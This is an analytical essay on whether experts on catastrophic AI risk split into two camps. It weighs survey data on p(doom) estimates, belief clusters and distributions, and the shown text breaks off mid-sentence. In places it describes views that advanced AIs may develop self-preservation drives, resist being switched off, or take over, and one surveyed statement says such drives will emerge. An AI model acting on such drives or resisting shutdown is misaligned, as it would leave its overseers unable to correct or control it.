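# Is expert opinion on catastrophic AI risk really split into two camps?

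## What it would mean for experts to form two camps

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Many state their view as a "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The two-camp claim, common in public debate, is that these experts fall into two separate groups, one that expects catastrophe and one that dismisses it, with few people in between.

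The usual illustration is a pair of computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and later founded the company AMI Labs, puts it far below 1%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) opens with this contrast and describes LeCun's probability as effectively zero. LeCun has not softened since, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

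The two men may not be answering the same question. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization. Yampolskiy asks over what period, and Fridman suggests a hundred years. Yampolskiy then compares controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes all humans in all domains, to building a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to work without a single bug on the first try and keep doing so for a century. His argument assumes that somebody has already built a superintelligence, so a person who doubts that anybody will do so this century could accept the whole argument and still report a low probability.

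Even if the two numbers do measure the same thing, they don't show what other experts think. Suppose that out of a hundred experts, one answers 99% and one answers 0.01%. The other ninety-eight might all answer 10%, split evenly between 2% and 90%, or scatter along the whole range. The distance from the lowest answer to the highest is the same in each case. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, call this distance "spread" and list it among nine things that scholars call polarization. They rate it a weak measure on its own, because it doesn't distinguish a lone outlier from the edge of a large cluster.

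Even lists of famous people's estimates include some in the middle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collects twelve published estimates. Three exceed 80%, two are 0.01% or lower, and the other seven lie between 10% and 50%, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. The twelve people were not chosen at random, and a striking estimate makes someone more likely to be listed, so the list doesn't prove that many experts at large hold middling views. The estimates also refer to different events. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions vary and that many estimates come without a time horizon. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears on these lists at 10% to 25%, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as giving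 a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which humanity can recover, and "existential" for harm from which it cannot.

### Two peaks, two packages, two groups

People who speak of camps may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

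One version of the two-camps claim is about probabilities. If it is true, a chart of how many experts give each answer should be bimodal, with a hump of low answers, a hump of high ones and a dip between them. A unimodal chart has one hump, however wide. Political scientists use the same idea for voters. The Polarization Research Lab, summarising work by Yphtach Lelkes, describes a public as polarized in this sense if many people are liberal, many are conservative and few are in between. Formal tests for two peaks exist, but their results can depend on the scale used.

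In the two-package version, experts' beliefs come in two groups, so knowing one of an expert's beliefs helps you predict the others. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and reports that this holds to a degree. Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" view.

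Field's network diagram links statements rather than people, so it doesn't directly show whether experts form two camps. It draws a link wherever the correlation reaches 0.25, and at that strength one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in another. Beliefs can also correlate strongly when people are spread continuously from very relaxed to very worried. Some experts also hold views that fit neither camp. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

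Finally, people may form two social or political groups, each with its own meetings, friends, funders and enemies. LeCun often talks about AI safety in these terms in his interview with Forlini. He says that many people in the field "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He calls the movement "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded", but neither remark is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Bramson and colleagues formally distinguish between groups identified by the peaks in a chart of opinions and groups defined by something other than opinion, such as region, profession or who talks to whom. The two methods may not produce the same groups.

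An invented panel shows how one version of the two-camps claim can be true while another is false. Eight experts each give a probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They also answer yes or no to two questions: will advanced AI have goals of its own, and could people always switch it off? The table shows three forms the panel's answers could take.

| What the panel has | Probabilities (%) | Answers to the two questions | Social ties |
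|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks only | 1, 1, 2, 2, 80, 80, 90, 90 | All four combinations occur among the low answers, and again among the high ones | All eight work together |
| Two packages only | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | Four experts say "own goals, no off switch"; four say "no goals, off switch works" | All eight work together |
| Two groups only | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | Each combination occurs twice, once in each group | Two groups of four that never meet; one holds 2, 6, 12 and 16, the other 4, 8, 10 and 14 |

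In the last row, the two groups have the same average, 9%, and the same mixture of beliefs, but they may still loathe each other. The panel with two peaks is the strangest of the three, but it is possible, because one expert at 90% may fear an AI with its own goals while another at 90% fears a terrorist with an obedient one. The three patterns may well overlap among real experts, but that needs to be checked. A quarrel on social media does not establish that fewer experts give middling estimates than high or low ones.

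### How researchers find out what experts think

The most common method is the survey, in which many people answer the same questions once, separately. Its weakness is that the people who reply may not be typical of experts as a whole. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten responded. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. If people with strong views are more likely to reply, a survey will find too few people in the middle, and readers can't detect this from the answers alone.

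In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to many questions and the organisers score them as events unfold. Rewarding accuracy discourages posturing, though nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes the best-known example, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. In nearly every category of participant, estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%. The highest median for any category was 4.75%. So knowing that a participant was an AI expert or a specialist in existential risk was little help in predicting their estimate.

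Shendruk concludes that such numbers are worthless, calling a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton would partly agree. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own estimate of 10% to 20%. This is a serious objection to treating the average expert's p(doom) as a measurement of the danger, but a much weaker objection to studying how experts differ. The two-camp claim is about how experts' estimates are distributed, and that can be studied even if the estimates are hunches.

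In a Delphi study, panel members answer the same questions anonymously in repeated rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of everyone's answers, and often of the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. Anonymity stops famous members from swaying the rest. But the feedback can draw people towards the middle, so the final round is a better guide to what the panel will accept than to how divided it was at the start.

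In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and ideally agree beforehand which results would count against each side. This suits the search for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. It can't show how many experts hold each view, because the organisers deliberately recruit from both ends of the range of opinion. If the participants' answers show two peaks, that is a result of how they were recruited.

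### Reading a set of probabilities

Suppose ten experts give these probabilities of an existential catastrophe, in per cent: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90.

The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the two middle answers when the number of answers is even. Here it is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, or 18.4%. It is so much higher than the median because a few high answers pull it up. If the person at 90% had said 20%, the mean would drop to 11.4% and the median would stay at 5%. Real surveys show the same pattern. Grey and Segerie cite a mean of 14.4% among AI researchers in 2023, while PauseAI gives medians of 5% to 10% for researchers that year, depending on the question.

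The interquartile range marks off the middle half of the answers. Split the ten into a lower five and an upper five and take the median of each: the range runs from 1% to 20%. (Other conventions give slightly different ends.)

A median of 5% means that at least half the panel answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more. It is not the share of experts who expect disaster, and the same median can come from complete agreement or from something close to two camps. In the panel above, one expert in ten thinks catastrophe more likely than not. If all ten had said 5%, the median would be the same, but nobody would expect disaster. If four had said 1%, two had said 5% and four had said 99%, the median would still be 5%, but four in ten would expect disaster. The median is also not the probability of the event, although Altchek wrote in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9%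 chance AI wipes us* that a study of 2,700 AI researchers indicated "only a 5% chance".

The interquartile range does better on this point. It has no width in the panel where everybody agrees and runs from 1% to 99% in the divided one. But a wide range can also come from answers spread evenly between the ends, so seeing a gap requires looking at all the answers.

You also have to choose a scale. On an ordinary percentage scale, 0.1% and 1% look almost identical, although one means odds of 1 to 999 and the other odds of 1 to 99. Log odds keep them apart. Take a probability *p*, divide it by 1 − *p* to get the odds, and take the logarithm:

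log odds = log₁₀( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

With logarithms to base ten, each step of one unit multiplies the odds by ten, and 50% sits at zero. The ten answers become:

| Answer (%) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −3.0 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

As percentages, six of the ten answers crowd into the bottom five points. As log odds they string out, and the crowd is gone.

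The published versions of Yampolskiy's estimate illustrate the same point at the other end. Field gives 99%, Altchek 99.9%, Scribner 99.99%, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* 99.999999%. All four are within one percentage point of each other, but their log odds are about 2, 3, 4 and 8, so the move from 99% to 99.999999% is three times as large as the move from 50% to 99%. TechRadar puts LeCun below 0.01%, which is −4 or lower in log odds. The right scale depends on the question. Percentages are better for judging how much expected harm is at stake, and log odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to change somebody's mind.

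### The labels, and the positions to test

The popular names for the camps, "doomers" and "accelerationists", are both older than the present dispute. In the 2000s "doomer" was an online word for people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and it later became general slang for a pessimist. The British critic Benjamin Noys popularized "accelerationism" in its modern sense around 2010, as an unfriendly name for the idea in political theory that radicals should speed capitalism up instead of resisting it. In 2022 a group of mostly pseudonymous posters on Twitter launched "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism, and urged the fastest possible technological progress. Field regards both labels as name-calling, but newspapers now use "doomers" as an ordinary word, for example in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French daily *Libération*.

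"Doomer" describes a forecast and "accelerationist" describes a policy, so one person can fit both labels. Elon Musk, for example, could pass for either. He told an audience in 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. His reason for going ahead, as TechRadar reports, was that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario".

That leaves three positions on expert opinion as a whole. The first is the two-camp claim, that experts form two separate groups with few people in between. The second is that opinion forms a continuum, which may be wide or narrow but has no gap separating two groups. The third is that experts form three or more groups. Somebody like Marcus, who is alarmed by what AI is doing now but unmoved by talk of extinction by 2030, would then belong to a separate group instead of counting as a moderate between Yampolskiy and LeCun.

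## The case that there are two camps

The two-camp claim is strongest when it says that experts' beliefs come in two packages, which doesn't require every expert to put the risk at 1% or 99%. If you expect advanced AI to have goals of its own, you have a reason to doubt that people could turn it off, since being turned off would usually keep it from reaching those goals. That doubt gives you a reason to want the problem solved before anyone builds such a system. The opposite beliefs fit together just as well. If advanced AI is a tool, it has no motive to stay on, and as long as people can turn it off, they can fix its faults as they appear.

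Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy roughly fit the two-camp picture. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares their arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast, using language models to break down what guests said into premises and conclusions. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep up with attacks, with everybody's AI assistant blocking manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. Anyone who accepts either man's premises will find most of his other beliefs easy to accept.

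Some participants in the debate say that the two sides' sets of beliefs can't be combined. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay likens AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is something like a separate species. *AI 2027*, published the same month, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Many readers looked for a position halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anybody who tries this may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence, each of which reinforces the others. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly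 Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic".

The claim also requires people to keep their packages of views after arguing with the other side, and there is some evidence that they do. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where better design can't remove them. They complain that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". Koçak and colleagues note that when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptical and 11 worried participants in 2023, months of discussion produced little convergence.

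In the podcast study, Koçak and colleagues extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. This looks like two camps with hardly anybody between them, although these are conclusions rather than people, and one guest can supply several. A few guests supplied both kinds, so the researchers had to discard 40 pairings of an optimistic with a pessimistic conclusion from the same speaker. The three labels also don't show how optimistic or pessimistic a conclusion is, so a mildly worried guest may be grouped with Yampolskiy.

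### What Field asked, and what the experts answered

Severin Field looked for the packages more directly, in a survey whose respondents were mostly not famous. Field mainly emailed people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and added about a hundred doctoral students, some twenty LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of the Cambridge programme. Of the 111 people who replied, two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and just under a tenth were safety researchers.

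Respondents first rated how well they knew eight technical concepts. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field took transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, had a language model pull out the main objections to worrying about AI risk, and reworded the nine most common. Each statement therefore covers a point that people dispute. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, here means AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

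| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean | Overall mean | Overall standard deviation | Overall share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.98 | 1.31 | 42% |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.34 | 1.17 | 57% |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.54 | 1.18 | 27% |
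| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.06 | 1.07 | 37% |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 | 1.19 | 43% |
| 6. We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 1.32 | 35% |
| 7. Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.39 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 8. Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.17 | 1.18 | 17% |
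| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 | 1.13 | 77% |

Statements 4, 5 and 6 make up the "controllable tool" cluster, and statements 7 and 9 make up the "uncontrollable agent" cluster. Views on when to build AGI correlated with these beliefs. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, compared with 1.8 for those who thought nobody should ever build it, though only 7% of the sample thought that.

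The widest gaps in the table are between safety researchers and everyone else, so if the survey contains two camps, this is the most likely division between them. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers average 1.57, while academics and industry staff both average above 3. But the safety researchers' averages come from very few people. Field lists ten safety researchers, but ten whole-number ratings can't average 1.86, and all nine means in the column are consistent with seven respondents. The three professions also barely differ on statement 7, which is close to the central claim of the "agent" view.

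Field randomly assigned each person one of four passages to read. Three were warnings: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on aligning AI with human aims, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers liked Russell's passage best. Afterwards, agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but both changes could have been due to chance.

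Field reads this resistance as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews", but the support is weak. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past that stage, or about 22 per passage if they were split evenly. A shift of a third of a point could easily go undetected in groups that small. Unchanged answers also don't show that people belong to camps, since someone in the middle could answer 3 both before and after the reading.

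### Linked beliefs are not the same as separate groups

Field's clusters are made up of statements, so inferring groups of people from them is risky. Height, arm length and shoe size are correlated more strongly than anything in Field's diagram, but that doesn't mean there are two kinds of people, large and small.

Suppose that every expert has some overall level of concern about AI, and that a chart of those levels shows a single hump. Each answer in the survey partly reflects the person's concern and partly reflects other things that have nothing to do with one another. For any two statements A and B, it then follows that

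correlation(A, B) = correlation(A, concern) × correlation(B, concern)

If two statements each have a correlation of 0.5 with concern, they have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, which is enough for a link in Field's diagram. Concern would then account for only a quarter of the variation in each answer. So a single dimension that is fairly loosely related to the answers, with most people in the middle of it, can produce the whole network.

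It can also produce two clusters, because the statements are worded in opposite directions. Worried people tend to agree with statements 7 and 9 and disagree with 4, 5 and 6, so answers correlate positively within each set and negatively between the sets. If Field had written "catastrophic risks are generally understated", the statement would probably have joined the "agent" cluster, though nobody's opinion would have changed.

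The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, gives a better test. On a five-point scale, a panel with half its members at 1 and half at 5 has a standard deviation of 2.0. An even spread over all five answers gives 1.41, and half at 2 with half at 4 gives 1.0. Field's figure for "catastrophic risks are overstated" is 1.19, and none of the nine statements exceeds 1.32. This rules out anything near an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". It doesn't rule out a milder split. Here are two invented panels of a hundred people answering that statement:

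| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hump | 11 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 12 |
| Two humps | 5 | 35 | 17 | 28 | 15 |

Both panels match Field's figures, with a mean of 3.13, a standard deviation of 1.19 and 43% agreeing. But one panel is a continuum and the other has a visible dip in the middle, so the published summary isn't enough to distinguish them.

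A count of how many people chose each answer would settle the matter, at least for this sample. The paper doesn't report one for this statement, and it refers readers to a GitHub repository for further plots without giving the address. It does give a full breakdown of answers on when to build AGI: 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. These answers have a single peak, at "eventually", and Field says they are strongly correlated with how seriously people take AI risk. However, the question was about when people want AGI built, not how dangerous they think AI is.

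Researchers can also search for groups of people directly. In latent class analysis, they try different numbers of groups and check which number best accounts for the combinations of answers people give. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies the method to the American public and finds four groups, the largest of which is the "Concerned Pragmatists", with 43% of people. This result doesn't show how experts divide, and the method can also divide a continuum into groups, so the groups it finds may not have gaps between them.

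### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field's explanation for the divide is that many sceptics may never have met the arguments. Four of the eight concepts in the familiarity test came from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would still tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The better people knew the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everybody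 else.

The first correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The second comparison looks stronger, but it depends on very few people, since 15% of those who knew scalable oversight is only three or four people.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether knowing about AI safety makes people worry or worrying leads them to learn about it. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the subject is silly, and safety researchers have made it their job. If the seven safety researchers in the table rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points above everyone else's on the five-point scale, they alone could account for more than half of the correlation. Knowing the term is also different from knowing the argument. About half the sample agreed that advanced AIs will develop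 drives for self-preservation and control, many more than knew the name of the theory that predicts this.

Field's own experiment doesn't fit well with the explanation that people are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. If that were the reason, reading an argument should make them less sceptical, and the passages hardly did. The short exposure, only five minutes, could explain the small effect, but it also weakens the claim that argument doesn't move people. The survey can't easily support both the idea that sceptics lack information and the idea that information does little to change the packages.

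Other people know the literature and still disagree. *AI as Normal Technology* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on instrumental rationality in its first footnote. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the field's traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seventeen interviews can't show how common such dissent is.

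### Beliefs that cross the divide

The most lopsided results in Field's table show agreement among respondents. About 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the average response was above the midpoint in all three professions. Only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time, and industry staff rejected that idea most firmly. The 77% figure may be somewhat inflated, since people who care about AI risk are more likely to answer a survey about it. The statement is also mild, with no threshold for how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic.

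These survey figures still count against the idea that experts' beliefs come in two packages. If 77% agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agree that those risks are overstated, the total is 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must hold one belief from each package. That is nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. The two beliefs are compatible, since someone may think that the danger is real and that other people exaggerate it.

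In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors and the two who wrote the rival "normal technology" essay list eleven points of agreement. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AIs to behave as people intend, and that AIs should not yet have autonomous control of critical systems. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop where participants tried and failed to find strongly held disagreements about the near term. They still disagree "wildly" about the long run. Experts may therefore split into two camps over what happens after AI can do nearly everything people can, without splitting so clearly over what to do next year.

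Narayanan and Kapoor make an economic argument that AI will spread slowly and a safety argument that people can control AI without first aligning it. They also concede that a reader can coherently accept the first argument without accepting the second.

More recently, Narayanan and Kapoor have drawn the main dividing line elsewhere. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes polarization between people who take the technology's potential seriously and people who take seriously the institutions and habits that slow its effects. On their account, many heads of AI companies share a worldview with some of the industry's fiercest critics, since both expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. An executive who promises a century of progress in a few years and a campaigner who wants to slow that executive down would then hold much the same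 beliefs about AI, although the two-camp claim puts them on opposite sides.

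## The case that opinion is a continuum

If experts fall into two camps, a large sample of them should show a gap in the middle. The largest samples come from AI Impacts, a research group that put nearly identical questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts promises the 2024 results "soon" in its *FAQ*, but they had still not appeared in March 2026. That month, the creator of a Manifold betting market on the survey's findings, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend its deadline to wait for them. The most recent answers available to examine are therefore from 2023.

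For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of the people they contacted replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so it gave people with strong views about extinction no special reason to reply. Respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole sample.

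The researchers asked about disaster in two ways. They asked respondents to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also asked respondents one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

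| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

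In the first row, the median is 5% and the interquartile range is 19 points wide, presumably running from 1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave between 1% and 20%, and a quarter gave 20% or more. For the mean to be 16.2%, the most worried quarter must have averaged at least 39%.

The half of respondents in the middle are hard to place in either camp. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% doesn't expect it, but hardly dismisses it either. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, depending on the question.

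Optimists and pessimists don't separate cleanly either. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This group is a third of the sample and more than half of everyone who put the risk at 5% or higher. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. A chart that places each person on a line from optimist to pessimist doesn't show this, because a researcher who expects either an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome can land on the same spot as one who expects little to happen.

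### A second peak or a long tail?

The best evidence for a separate group of very worried researchers is a change between the first two surveys. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) orders machine-learning researchers' answers by the probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome. The share of respondents who put that probability at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9%, or about fifty people, in 2022.

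Those fifty people were not isolated from the other 2022 respondents. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 25% of respondents answered 0% and 48% answered 10% or more. It follows that 27% answered above zero but below 10%, and that 39% answered at least 10% but less than 50%. Two thirds of the sample therefore fell between those who saw no risk and those who thought disaster at least as likely as not.

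The table below shows the shape of the 2023 distribution in more detail. Its bands differ in width, so the last column divides each share by the number of percentage points the band covers.

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, 2023 | Share of respondents | Share per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% | 8.4 |
| 5% to below 10% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 10% to below 25% | 28% | 1.9 |
| 25% or more | 10% | 0.1 |

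The last column falls throughout, as it would for a single peak near the bottom of the scale with a long tail. If there were two sizeable peaks, it would fall and then rise again. The top band is wide enough to hide a bump, perhaps at 50%, but any such bump contains at most a tenth of the sample, and some of it would come from heaping, the tendency to answer in round numbers. The bottom band could also hide differences of opinion, since a researcher who types 0% may mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

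The share of very worried researchers can also triple without any new group forming. Suppose researchers' levels of worry follow a bell curve, with 3% of them above some line. If the curve keeps its centre but becomes 40% wider, 9% will be above the same line. That would fit the surveys, in which the median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The median is a slightly imperfect guide, though, because 5% is a popular answer and the median can stay there while opinion shifts.

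If a second camp was forming in 2022, the 2023 survey doesn't show it growing. Only one in ten respondents in 2023 gave a probability of 25% or more, so the share giving 50% or more can hardly have risen and probably fell. The mean for extremely bad outcomes dropped from 14% to 9%, although answers to the separate extinction questions barely changed.

Most of the multiple-choice questions also produced a single peak. The table shows four of them, with the answers ordered so that concern, or belief in very rapid progress, increases from left to right.

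| Question | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem that AI may do what people ask for instead of what they want? (2022) | 4% | 14% | 24% | 37% | 21% |
| Should society give AI safety research more priority? (2022) | 2% | 9% | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| What speed of AI progress would make you most optimistic, from "much faster" to "much slower"? (2023) | 16% | 23% | 27% | 30% | 5% |
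| Will AI that does nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years? (2022) | 20% | 26% | 21% | 26% | 7% |

The last row is the exception, with peaks at "unlikely" and "likely" and a dip at "about even chance". Its subject is close to recursive self-improvement, which Scott Alexander treats as a crux, so a real dip would be important. But only 386 people answered, and the dip amounts to about twenty of them, so it could well be chance. The 2016 answers to the same question had no dip.

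Opinion on the speed of development may have moved since 2023, when only 35% of respondents preferred slower progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two results aren't directly comparable, because stopping wasn't among the choices in 2023. If opinion did shift, a continuum could explain the new majority, since 27% of respondents preferred the current speed in 2023 and only some of them would have had to change their minds.

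### The spread among AI safety leaders

If expert opinion were split into two camps, nearly everyone who works on existential risk would be in the same one, so they should be the most uniform group in the debate. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field who were due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. All of them had agreed to share their answers.

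Their estimates of the chance of disaster ran from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 14% and 50%. The most common band was 20% to 29%.

Another, smaller cluster gave estimates of 50% or more, including nine people who gave 70% or more. This may be a second peak, though in a sample of 59, a few people choosing the same round number can create one. Even if the peak is real, it doesn't support the two-camp claim, because a line drawn just below 50% would separate worried specialists from very worried ones, and both groups take catastrophe seriously.

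Part of the spread comes from differences in what people counted as disaster. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be so bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The sample probably understates the range of opinion in other respects, because people who think the danger is small rarely attend a summit about it.

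The AI safety leaders' answers overlap with those of ordinary AI researchers, many of whom are more worried than some of the leaders. A quarter of the leaders gave a probability of 14% or less. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the next hundred years, about a quarter of them gave 20% or more.

The leaders also disagreed about priorities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into stopping people from using AI to seize power. On average, the leaders slightly favoured putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most closely associated with the "doomer" camp.

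### What one number per person leaves out

All of these charts show each expert's forecast as a single number. Two people who both answer 10% look identical, even if one settled on that number after years of thought and the other would accept anything from 1% to 40%. Researchers have to ask for a range to find out how firmly experts hold their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer a new survey each month. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. Members of the public also take part, as do superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The experts spent a median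 of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing.

On many numerical questions, members give a median forecast, which they think the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. They also give a low figure, with a 25% chance that the truth is below it, and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the truth is above it. For example, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a 25% chance that the share would be below 9%.

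Experts disagreed widely on some questions. The top quarter predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter predicted less than 10%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

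A standard identity from statistics gives the idea behind such a split:

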